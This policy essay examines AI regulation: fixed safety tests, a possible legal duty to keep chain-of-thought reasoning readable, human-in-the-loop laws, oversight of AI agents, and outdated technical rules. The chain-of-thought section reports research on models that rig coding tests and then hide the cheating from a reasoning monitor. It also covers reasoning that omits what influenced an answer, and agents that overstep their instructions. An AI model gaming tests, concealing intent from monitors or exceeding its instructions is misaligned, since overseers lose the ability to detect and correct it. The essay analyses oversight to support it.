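One of two good arguments for fixed tests is that they make results comparable. Two developers might each report that their model can't help an amateur make a dangerous virus, when one gave its model ten minutes and no tools and the other gave its model a week and specialist software. Both could call their method state of the art, but only a common test would show which model was less capable.

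The other argument is that a numerical threshold is easier to enforce. If a model refuses only 270 of 300 questions, an official can point to the 95% minimum in the Chinese standard. To show that an evaluation fell short of the state of the art, the official would have to argue about a changing research field with a company that employs many of the leading researchers.

Results under the Chinese standard are hard to compare because each company writes its own test questions. Two companies that both report 92% have used different tests, and under the 2024 rules each could score its own. The company that wrote harder questions may well have the safer model.

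Its pass marks are easier to enforce, though less precise than they appear. On a random sample of 300 questions with a 95% pass mark, a model that would refuse 94% of all suitable questions would still pass a little more than a quarter of the time, and a model that would refuse 96% would fail about one time in seven. Larger samples would reduce these errors but would not improve the questions.

A regulator could make results comparable by giving every developer the same questions, but it would have to keep them secret. Developers would have a strong incentive to train on any that leaked, and each round of testing would give them another chance to learn what the questions were like. The regulator would need a steady supply of new questions and would have to show that each batch was as hard as the last.

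Governments have started to standardise evaluation practice, but not the test questions. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published best practices for automated evaluations. They cover multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks, which evaluators often grade with a written rubric, but not how evaluators should build their own tests. The Joint Research Centre has also published an external study of how safety benchmarks could help assess systemic risk. If the Commission published a list of accepted benchmarks, results would be easier to compare, but the list would start to become outdated.

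A fixed test does the least harm when it is only a minimum requirement. The American analogue phone rule let carriers build whatever else they liked, and a law could require an old test alongside newer ones. The old test would show whether a new model refused fewer dangerous requests than its predecessor, and it would cost little to run. But companies and officials might come to treat the minimum as enough.

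### Should the law protect readable reasoning?

One way of overseeing AI depends heavily on how developers build it today. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, usually in ordinary language, before they answer. A person or a second model can read these steps, known as a chain of thought, for signs of trouble.

Baker and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that reading a model's reasoning can work very well for catching cheating. Their model was learning to write code and sometimes rigged the tests that checked its work, often after writing that it planned to. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions.

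In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), more than 40 researchers from several companies and institutes urged developers to preserve the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. They argued that today's models can do only limited work between one written word and the next, so on hard problems the models have to use the text as working memory. A model planning something complicated would therefore probably have to write down part of the plan.

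*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may not stay possible to monitor AI models by reading their written reasoning. More reinforcement learning, which rewards results regardless of how the reasoning reads, could lead models to drift away from plain language. Developers might also train the written reasoning to look good, or adopt designs that don't reason in words at all. Researchers at Meta had already built an experimental model that feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into text (Hao and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*).

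Even readable reasoning can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write the hint down, so the result does not refute the working-memory argument.

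European rules currently give some outside evaluators access to a model's chains of thought, but don't require models to produce them. Under the code, developers share them "if available", so a developer that switched to a design without them would have nothing to hand over.

A legal duty on all AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable would help most by removing the competitive pressure to abandon it, at least within the law's territory. Without such a duty, if a model that didn't reason in words turned out to be cheaper or more capable, a company that avoided that design for safety reasons would lose customers to one that used it. The duty would also preserve a method of oversight while researchers look for others, such as tools that interpret a model's internal activity.

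The drawback is that such a duty would be a design standard, ruling out a whole family of models when nobody yet knows how good they might become. Whether this would be a harmful freeze depends on what else could do the monitor's job. Chrysler's lean-burn engine lost because it could not achieve the nitrogen oxide cuts Congress wanted, and a model that nobody can oversee would similarly fail to achieve the law's purpose. But if researchers learned to read a model's internal activity as reliably as its text, the law would exclude an equally safe design.

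The duty would also be hard to enforce. A regulator that only checked whether the reasoning looked honest would encourage developers to train it to look honest. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but learned not to reveal this in its reasoning. The regulator would have to test whether the reasoning discloses what influenced the model's answers, perhaps by planting hints as the Anthropic researchers did, and it would need new kinds of hint as models learned to recognise the old ones.

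An equivalence clause could let developers give up readable reasoning if they showed that another method caught at least as much misbehaviour. But as with medical devices, a tool that missed some cheating in code might fail the comparison even if it detected sandbagging much better.

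## Could human-in-the-loop requirements fix one form of oversight?

A requirement to keep AI models' reasoning readable would help only if somebody read it. Most laws on human oversight have a simpler requirement, that a person check a machine's answer before anyone acts on it. This suits a credit score, but not an AI agent that takes thousands of actions in an afternoon or a driverless truck with nobody on board to check its decisions.

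### One answer, one person

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems, and it applies from December 2027 at the earliest. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight measures should fit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must also be able to interpret the system's output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so it is less strict than its reputation suggests.

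The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on security cameras to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act's recitals, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explain that a wrong match can have serious consequences, and allow the software's operator to be one of the two. But EU or national law can drop the requirement where the check is considered disproportionate for police, border control, migration and asylum work, which are likely to be the main uses.

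Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A company may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene. Adding a token human doesn't exempt a company from the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

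In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could make it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The wider package was still before the Council and Parliament in July, when EDRi published *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

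American states have legislated one occupation at a time. Since January 2025, California has let only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional deny, delay or change insured care as not medically necessary. Arizona and Maryland, among others, have passed similar laws. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, though licensed therapists may use AI for support work. California has since barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

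Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947 in September 2026, and it covers dismissals and discipline from July 2027. He had vetoed a broader version in 2025 because it required businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" to give notice (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", which the law doesn't define, a person has to corroborate the result from the underlying data or from other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.

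| Rule | What a person must do | The machine it pictures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to interpret, override and stop the system | One whose outputs a person can follow as it runs |
| AI Act, biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | One that proposes a match and waits |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Make the decision, or in some cases review it on request | One that decides about one individual |
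| California, health insurance | A clinician decides whether to refuse care | One that recommends for or against a treatment |
| Illinois, therapy | A therapist talks to the client and approves any AI-drafted treatment plan | One that helps a therapist behind the scenes |
| California, SB 947 | Corroborate the result before punishing or dismissing anyone | One that issues a "score, classification, or recommendation" |

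Human reviewers can often catch a system's mistakes. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer has to discard the result. The reviewer catches the error because the file contains information the software didn't have.

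The check is weaker if AI also wrote the file. An employer might use one system to summarise customer complaints, another to draft performance reviews and a third to recommend dismissals. The reviewer would then be comparing one AI system's output with that of the others, and that would probably count as corroboration under SB 947.

### How well people check machines

A law that requires a human decision may produce only a signature. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up routine claims and that patients had already received the care.

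Ben Green, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), he found that they require things people mostly can't do, such as spotting a faulty prediction or knowing when to depart from a good one. He also argued that these policies do harm, because an agency can justify a poor algorithm by pointing to the human overseer, then blame that person when things go wrong. In 2025 he also told the Financial Times that people who review automated decisions tend to have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

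Much of Green's evidence predates chatbots, but newer experiments have had similar results. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken at least 20 hours of training in AI. Half the doctors saw correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group's diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% and the second's 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The study is small, and real advice should be wrong less than half the time, although rarer errors may be harder to notice. The doctors had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, so the result is awkward for Article 14, which relies partly on making overseers aware of automation bias.

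Human reviewers can also pass on an AI's bias. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured one race. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates without the AI or with a neutral one, but followed a biased AI's preference up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers rather than recruiters, and their choices did not affect anyone's job.

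Small details of the procedure matter. In an experiment with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting one meant having to supply a correction. Under SB 947, accepting the machine's conclusion takes the extra work, because the employer has to find support for it before acting on it. A reviewer who finds none can stop there. This requirement is probably the best-designed part of the law.

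Human oversight also helps only if people add something the machine lacks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In a test of 92 doctors on patient management decisions, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who couldn't, but no higher than GPT-4 by itself. As machines improve, human checks will lower accuracy on more tasks.

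Dividing the work carefully between people and software can still beat using either alone. In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that procedure or to one in which software first scored each scan. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Software-assisted screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading by radiologists. In the final results, published in January 2026, the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per thousand women in the software group and 1.76 in the other, so the software-assisted procedure was no worse at avoiding missed cancers.

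A law requiring two readers for every mammogram would have ruled out the better procedure. The AI Act similarly requires two people to check face matches, but how much the second person helps depends on how independent the two checks are. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of wrong matches, together they catch 84%. If the same convincing resemblance fools both, the second adds little. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists from face-recognition software and found error rates of over 50%. Passport officers who used such software at work did no better than students, though specialist examiners made considerably fewer mistakes. One specialist may be a better safeguard than two ordinary officials, but would not meet the Act's two-person requirement.

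Overseers can also lose the skills they need. After Polish clinics introduced software that spots growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, so something else may have changed too. In an experiment at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a person overseeing an AI programmer has to do.

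### Two thousand approvals

These studies mostly concern one recommendation at a time. An AI agent asked to fix a fault in a company's software may open files, run commands, install packages and search the web, and each result determines what it does next. If it takes 2,000 steps and a person spends 15 seconds approving each, the approvals take more than eight hours, which may be as long as the person would need to do the job.

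Reading every step wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem either. An agent might look up a customer's record, write a summary and email it to an outside address. Each step is ordinary, and the harm comes from the combination. Someone who approves steps one by one has to remember the earlier ones and guess what the agent is trying to do.

In practice, users often stop checking each step. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were presumably harmless. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns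 compared with 5%. They had moved from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

Most proposals for overseeing agents try to put the person's attention where it counts:

- A person approves the agent's plan, and after that only actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting a database or sending money.
- The developer runs the agent in a sealed environment with few permissions, so that many of its possible mistakes can't spread.
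- A second AI model watches every action and refers suspicious ones to a person, who also reviews a sample of the logs afterwards.

OpenAI researchers recommended versions of all these ideas in 2023. In January 2026, Singapore's government adopted the first in a voluntary framework for agents that asks companies to define checkpoints for human approval. Using a second model as a monitor does not fully replace a person. When Anthropic tested such a monitor on a small set of real cases in which its agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17% of them.

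Anthropic argues that a law requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from that view because it sells agents, but its usage data and the arithmetic support the argument. Current laws mostly avoid this mistake. SB 947 and the GDPR apply to a consequential decision, however many steps led to it, which works much like a checkpoint. Article 14's requirement that people be able to halt a system suits agents well, but its requirement that people be able to interpret the output is harder to apply when the output is a week's work.

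### Who puts out the triangles?

An American trucking rule assumes that a driver is present, so driverless trucks cannot fully comply with it. If a truck stops on a highway, its driver must switch on the hazard lights and set out warning devices within ten minutes. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) quotes the rule, which requires one device about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. The devices must be three reflective triangles or at least six flares. A driverless truck can switch on its lights but cannot set out the devices, and a flashing beacon was not allowed as a replacement because separate rules require lamps on trucks to burn steadily.

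Waymo and Aurora, which develop driverless vehicles, asked for an exemption so they could use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab. Their request went out for public comment in March 2023. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, may grant an exemption only if operating under it would probably be at least as safe as following the rule. It refused in December 2024, for reasons given in its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024).

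The firms had submitted two studies. In Waymo's, 48 people drove past a parked truck on a test track. In daylight, after a curve, all 12 drivers who passed triangles noticed and recognised the truck, but only 9 of the 12 who passed beacons did. Aurora recorded how over 7,000 passing vehicles reacted on a Texas interstate. Slightly more drivers responded to the beacons overall, but fewer did in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so the agency couldn't tell whether drivers were reacting to the beacon or to the truck.

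Some of these objections were stronger than others. If beacons and triangles were equally visible and three of 24 drivers missed the truck, all three would by chance be in the beacon group about one time in nine. But the agency was right that the request was vague. The firms wanted it to cover every operator of driverless trucks in the country and any beacon "of similar effectiveness", without saying who would decide what was similar.

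Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the agency gave it a three-month waiver, renewable unless a safety problem emerged (FMCSA, 2025). In April 2026, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption From Aurora* (2026) reported that Aurora had run 34 trucks for over 500,000 miles during that first term, with the beacons on for nearly ten hours and no crashes involving them. Ten hours without a crash is encouraging but weak evidence, since most trucks stopped on a shoulder for ten hours would not be hit either.

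The agency granted a five-year exemption starting on 7 October 2026. Any operator of trucks that drive themselves within set conditions can use it after notifying the agency. The beacons must have a backup power supply and come on within five minutes, half the time a driver has to set out triangles, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026). Operators must report crashes within five days and file annual reports.

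The agency had the same two studies, plus the ten hours, when it changed its mind. According to Infobae, the agency now concluded that motorists began braking or changing lanes farther away when they saw beacons. It also shifted the burden of proof. In 2024 it faulted the firms for not showing how beacons would work on a truck lying on its side. In 2026, when the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, raised the same worry, the agency replied that it had no data suggesting beacons would fail more often than triangles, which people can knock over or misplace. The tighter specification and the reporting duties justify some of the change, and the presidency had also changed hands. A van driver challenged the waivers in court, and on 5 October the Seventh Circuit refused to suspend them while it considered the case.

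The triangle rule was an obstacle to driverless trucks for a little over two and a half years, from the first request to the first waiver. Reason's *The Trump Administration Waives Obscure Safety Rule Blocking Driverless Trucks* (2025) called it a de facto ban, which goes too far, because Aurora started driverless deliveries in Texas in the spring of 2025, months before the waiver. In their first application, the firms described the alternatives as unnecessarily costly. The rule would have become a larger obstacle as Aurora grew from about 100 trucks to the thousands it expects.

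The freeze has lasted longer for trucks with drivers. They must still use triangles, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026), even though the strongest safety argument for beacons is that drivers don't have to walk 100 feet along a highway at night. The agency agreed in 2024 that this was promising but said nobody had given it the data. Individual truckers lack the commercial reason Aurora had to pay for studies.

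Rules for cars presume a driver as well. The American brake standard requires a foot pedal. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed to drop the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls, while keeping the required stopping distances. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the distance for those vehicles would be measured from the electronic command to brake instead of the press of the pedal. Another standard requires a label about tyres on the "driver's side", which a car without a driver's seat doesn't have. NHTSA proposed to allow the left side instead, according to National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026).

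These piecemeal repairs are slow, so the agency also grants exemptions. In July 2026 it let Zoox sell rides in a purpose-built robotaxi that doesn't meet parts of eight standards (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). The eight standards include the rules on windscreen wipers and rear visibility, and standard 208, the crash-protection rule from Patricia Wood's case.

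The steering wheel requirement may go next. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that it made no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that no person would ever drive. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, replied that a wheel would help if a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and somebody had to move it. That is a reasonable point, though the standard's drafters never considered that use. A rule written to address it would require some way for emergency crews to move the car, which might not be a wheel.

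### When the person is the point

Nobody set out to preserve the work of placing triangles, but other rules require a person for reasons that a better machine wouldn't remove. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles that a human overseer may play. Besides correcting errors, a person may be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it, slow the process down, or treat the individual concerned with dignity. The scholars complain that lawmakers rarely say which role they want, so the overseer has no clear purpose and often lacks the time, information or authority to do the job.

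The evidence on automation bias has little bearing on some of these roles. A judge may be less consistent than a statistical model when sentencing people to prison, but many people would still want a judge, because a court owes the defendant a hearing from somebody who can understand what prison means. France took this view in 1978, when it barred courts from basing a judgment about a person's behaviour on automated profiling. Improvements in computing since then have given no obvious reason to repeal the rule.

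Accountability gives a similar reason. SB 947's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans" (ITPro, *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*, 2026). A dismissed employee can question a manager, complain about one and use what the manager says to sue the company. But accountability needs a reviewer with real power. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described overseers as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. SB 947 requires the dismissal notice to give the employee a contact, who may not be the person who did the review.

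*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Each replacement of an official or manager with a more accurate system could look sensible, yet together the replacements could leave the public with little influence over institutions that no longer need them. On this view, the slowness of human review is part of its value. The argument is speculative, and it supports keeping people in positions of real authority more than it supports having a clerk confirm each output. It applies most clearly to nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them, and no gain in accuracy would be a good reason to reopen that agreement.

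The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that dignity favours human decisions as often as defenders of the dignity argument suppose. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human officials are also opaque, biased and hard to challenge, and suggests that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A person wrongly refused a benefit by a tired caseworker has not obviously been treated with more respect than one correctly approved by a program. California's insurance law avoids much of this problem because it requires a clinician only for decisions to refuse, delay or change treatment, so an insurer can let software approve treatment straight away.

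Legislators could ask whether they would still want the person if the machine proved better at the task. They probably would for sentencing or launching missiles, so a permanent rule does no harm there. Rules on triangles and brake pedals should describe the result instead, because legislators would accept a better machine. Illinois's therapy ban is harder to classify. Some people think therapy is inherently a relationship between two people, so the ban protects what they value. But the state presented it mainly as protection from unqualified and unsafe advice, and the evidence on that can change. In a 2025 trial with 210 adults, people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot reported an average fall of 51% in symptoms of depression, far more than people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, and the trial didn't compare the chatbot with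 a human therapist. The trial doesn't show that Illinois was wrong in 2025, but if larger trials find similar benefits, the ban will keep a useful treatment from people who can't get an appointment with a therapist.

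## How long have outdated rules lasted, and what got them changed?

The harm from a rule like Illinois's therapy ban depends largely on how soon lawmakers revisit it once the evidence changes. The older rules on television, fuel, phones, cars and medical devices lasted from three years to half a century. The table gives the year each rule began, the year by which something better was available, and the year the rule changed.

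| Rule | Adopted | Better option available | Changed | Years in force | Years after the better option | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS colour television, US | 1950 | 1953 | 1953 | 3 | Under 1 | Hardly anyone owned a set, and manufacturers backed a compatible system |
| 2% oxygen in gasoline, US | 1990 | By 1999 | 2005 | 15 | About 6 | Polluted wells, state bans on MTBE, and an ethanol quota that satisfied corn states |
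| 900 MHz band reserved for GSM, EU | 1987 | About 2007 | 2009 | 22 | About 2 | Operators wanted the band for 3G |
| Analogue phone service, US | 1981 | Early 1990s | 2008 | 27 | About 15 | Competition and a compulsory review |
| NEDC driving cycle, Europe | 1970, extended 1990 | By 1996 | 2017 | 27 to 47 | About 21 | Evidence that cars did far worse on the road |
| 510(k) predicates, US | 1976 | Disputed | Still in force | 50 | Unknown | Nothing yet |

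Dating when a better option became available involves some judgment. The 21-year delay for the European driving cycle counts from 1996, when the EPA adopted test cycles with higher speeds and harder acceleration. Counting from 2014, when a United Nations group agreed on the cycle that eventually replaced it, gives a delay of three years. The 510(k) route has no agreed date because the Institute of Medicine called for a new system in 2011 but did not design one.

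How long a rule lasted is a poor guide to the harm it did. The GSM directive reserved a radio band for GSM for 22 years, but for most of that time few European operators wanted to use it for anything else.

### What held the changes up

Equipment already in use helps to explain both the fastest change and one of the slowest. The black-and-white sets in people's homes worked against CBS's colour system. The phone rule was harder for the FCC to end because crash-alert systems, burglar alarms and donated handsets relied on analogue service.

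Whether a change takes something away from people also matters. When Europe opened the 900 MHz band to 3G, existing GSM phones kept working, whereas ending the analogue rule let carriers shut down a network that some people still needed.

Gasoline has almost no installed base because drivers burn it within weeks. The oxygen requirement still lasted six years after refiners had shown they could do without it, because only Congress could remove it and Congress dealt with it as part of a much larger energy bill. An earlier version of that bill stalled in the Senate in 2003, partly over a clause protecting makers of the gasoline additive MTBE from lawsuits.

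Statutes did not always change more slowly than agency rules in these cases. The FCC could have ended the analogue requirement on its own at any time, but kept it for about 15 years after digital service arrived. Amending the GSM directive required the European Parliament and the member states to agree, and they did so within two years of the Commission's proposal.

Other laws can also come to depend on a rule. The EU had based its carbon dioxide targets for cars on measurements from the old driving cycle, so a new test would have immediately made the same targets stricter. Until 2020, officials used software to convert results from the new test into their equivalents under the old one. Carmakers had met their targets partly by exploiting the old test, so they had no reason to hurry the change.

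Only the analogue phone rule ended through a compulsory review. A 1996 law requires the FCC to reconsider its telecommunications rules every two years and to repeal those that competition has made unnecessary. The commission proposed ending the analogue requirement in one of these reviews in 2001 and voted to do so about 15 months later.

Compulsory reviews don't always work so well. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to deal with the high-risk devices that were still temporarily allowed to use the 510(k) route, but the agency didn't require full applications for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. One likely reason for the difference is that large phone companies wanted the analogue rule gone and followed the FCC's review closely, while the hip makers were better off if the FDA did nothing.

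### The rules nobody remembers

The five rules in the table that have changed did so about nine years, on average, after a better option appeared. The rules in the table are well known because they went wrong, so that average can't be applied to technical rules in general.

An invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose ten rules go out of date every year, and agencies fix nine of them after three years and the tenth after 20. The average delay is (9 × 3 + 1 × 20) ÷ 10 = 4.7 years. At any given time, though, 47 outdated rules are in force, made up of 27 that agencies will fix after three years and 20 that will last for 20. Someone who surveyed these rules would find that 43% were the slow kind, although only one in ten of the rules that go out of date each year is. The average delay among the 47 would be about ten years. If the person then wrote about only the most notorious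 ones, the average would approach 20.

The table has a smaller bias in the other direction, because its average leaves out the 510(k) route, whose delay is still growing. Choosing only failures also makes the causes harder to identify. Congress may often update technical requirements promptly, but the table would not include those cases.

### Is rulemaking ossified?

Legal scholars have studied whether American agencies have become too slow to make and change rules. Agencies usually make rules through notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal, invite public comments, and then publish a final rule with their reasons. Repealing a rule takes the same steps.

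In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) thought that agencies were already looking for ways around notice and comment. He expected them to drop some rules, delay others, abandon proposals halfway and rely on informal guidance instead. Dickinson applies his complaint about cumbersome procedure to AI law.

McGarity mainly blamed the courts. From the early 1970s, judges took what they called a "hard look" at new rules, requiring agencies to justify their choices in detail and explain why they had rejected alternatives. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied similar scrutiny to a repeal. The Reagan administration had scrapped the passive-restraint requirement in standard 208, the crash-protection rule in Patricia Wood's case, and the Court held that the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require air bags. An agency may therefore need almost as much evidence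 to remove a rule as to write one.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against the Department of the Interior's record. They matched its notice-and-comment proposals from 1950 to 1990 with 2,718 final rules. They chose the department because its main agencies had existed throughout the period and regulated subjects as different as mining, grazing and endangered species. If McGarity was right, the department should have made fewer rules after the mid-1970s and taken longer to make them.

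The Interior Department issued over 50% more final rules a year on average in 1976–90 than in 1955–75. Yearly output fell by 36% at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and 19% at the National Park Service, but rose by over 170% at the Fish and Wildlife Service. The average time from proposal to final rule differed little between the two periods, and most rules took less than a year.

The rise in volume is weak evidence against ossification. Congress had given the department more to do, so it could have issued more rules than before and still fallen further behind. Much of the Fish and Wildlife Service's increase came from the Endangered Species Act of 1973.

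Other studies have also found less ossification than McGarity feared. Jordan (2000) looked at 61 cases from 1985 to 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington sent a rule back to an agency. The agency failed to recover any of what it had set out to do in only five of them.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that Yackee and Yackee had left out the time agencies spend on a rule before proposing it. Agencies do much of their work in that period because courts may strike down a final rule that differs too much from the proposal. He cited a study of 90 EPA rules that averaged four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. By that ratio, a rule that took two years after the proposal would have taken more than seven years in total.

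That extrapolation probably goes too far. The 90 rules limited toxic air pollution from industry and were likely harder to write than most of the Interior Department's. Even if the same ratio held, a rule finished one year after its proposal would have taken less than four years overall.

Pierce's better argument is that ossification affects only high-stakes, controversial rules, about 100 a year. Thousands of minor rules go through easily, and they dominate the Interior Department's figures. He conceded that studies of major rules usually cover only one or a few cases each. Yackee and Yackee consider this a serious weakness, because scholars who generalise from famous cases may mistake unusual rules for typical ones. The table of outdated rules has the same selection problem.

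The two sides also disagree about when ossification began. Pierce dates it well before 1975, so he thinks comparing the years before and after 1975 can't detect it. He would rather compare modern rules with those made before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed agency actions. In 1852 Congress set up a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board only had to give reasons for its actions, and no court could review them. It did what was needed within five years. Such a board could also have kept a bad boiler rule for decades, and boat owners could not have challenged it in court.

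The evidence suggests that ordinary rules move quickly, but a few important ones can take years. Rules on advanced AI would probably be among the slow ones, because companies and safety groups would fight over them.

Neither side measured how soon agencies return to a rule that has become outdated. *Dynamic Rulemaking* notes that standard guides to American rulemaking hardly mention revising a final rule. Procedure explains little of the delay in the two American cases in the table that took longest to fix. Notice and comment did not affect when Congress repealed the oxygen requirement, and it took only about 15 months of the roughly 15 years between the arrival of digital phones and the end of the analogue rule.

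### AI rules have changed quickly so far

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, from October 2023 to January 2025, and President Trump could end it with just a signature. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed turning the order's reporting duty into an ordinary regulation, which would have been harder to repeal, but it didn't finish the regulation before the order ended.

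The EU amended its AI Act through its normal legislative process in about eight months. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than two years after the Act did. The Act's duties for many high-risk systems would have begun six days later.

The amendment delayed the start date for uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the law.

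The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to count on a further extension. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to amend the Act a second time or let the duties take effect without them.

The delay also gives companies longer to start selling systems that the high-risk rules won't cover. A system already on sale when the rules take effect is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and so is every later copy of the same model. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A firm could start selling hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years, but if it redesigned the software to make it fairer, it would have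 to meet all the requirements. American law similarly let manufacturers keep selling the devices they already sold in 1976. Such exemptions give companies a reason to leave old designs alone, though probably a weaker one for software, because customers expect frequent updates.

Some of the other changes made the Act more flexible. The Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for how companies monitor high-risk systems after sale, and will publish a voluntary one instead. It can also limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements where other EU product laws protect people equally well. The law firm Steptoe notes that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in place, and the compute threshold did not change either.

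Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and most of them remain. But besides changing the dates, lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main system and into the separate law on machines.

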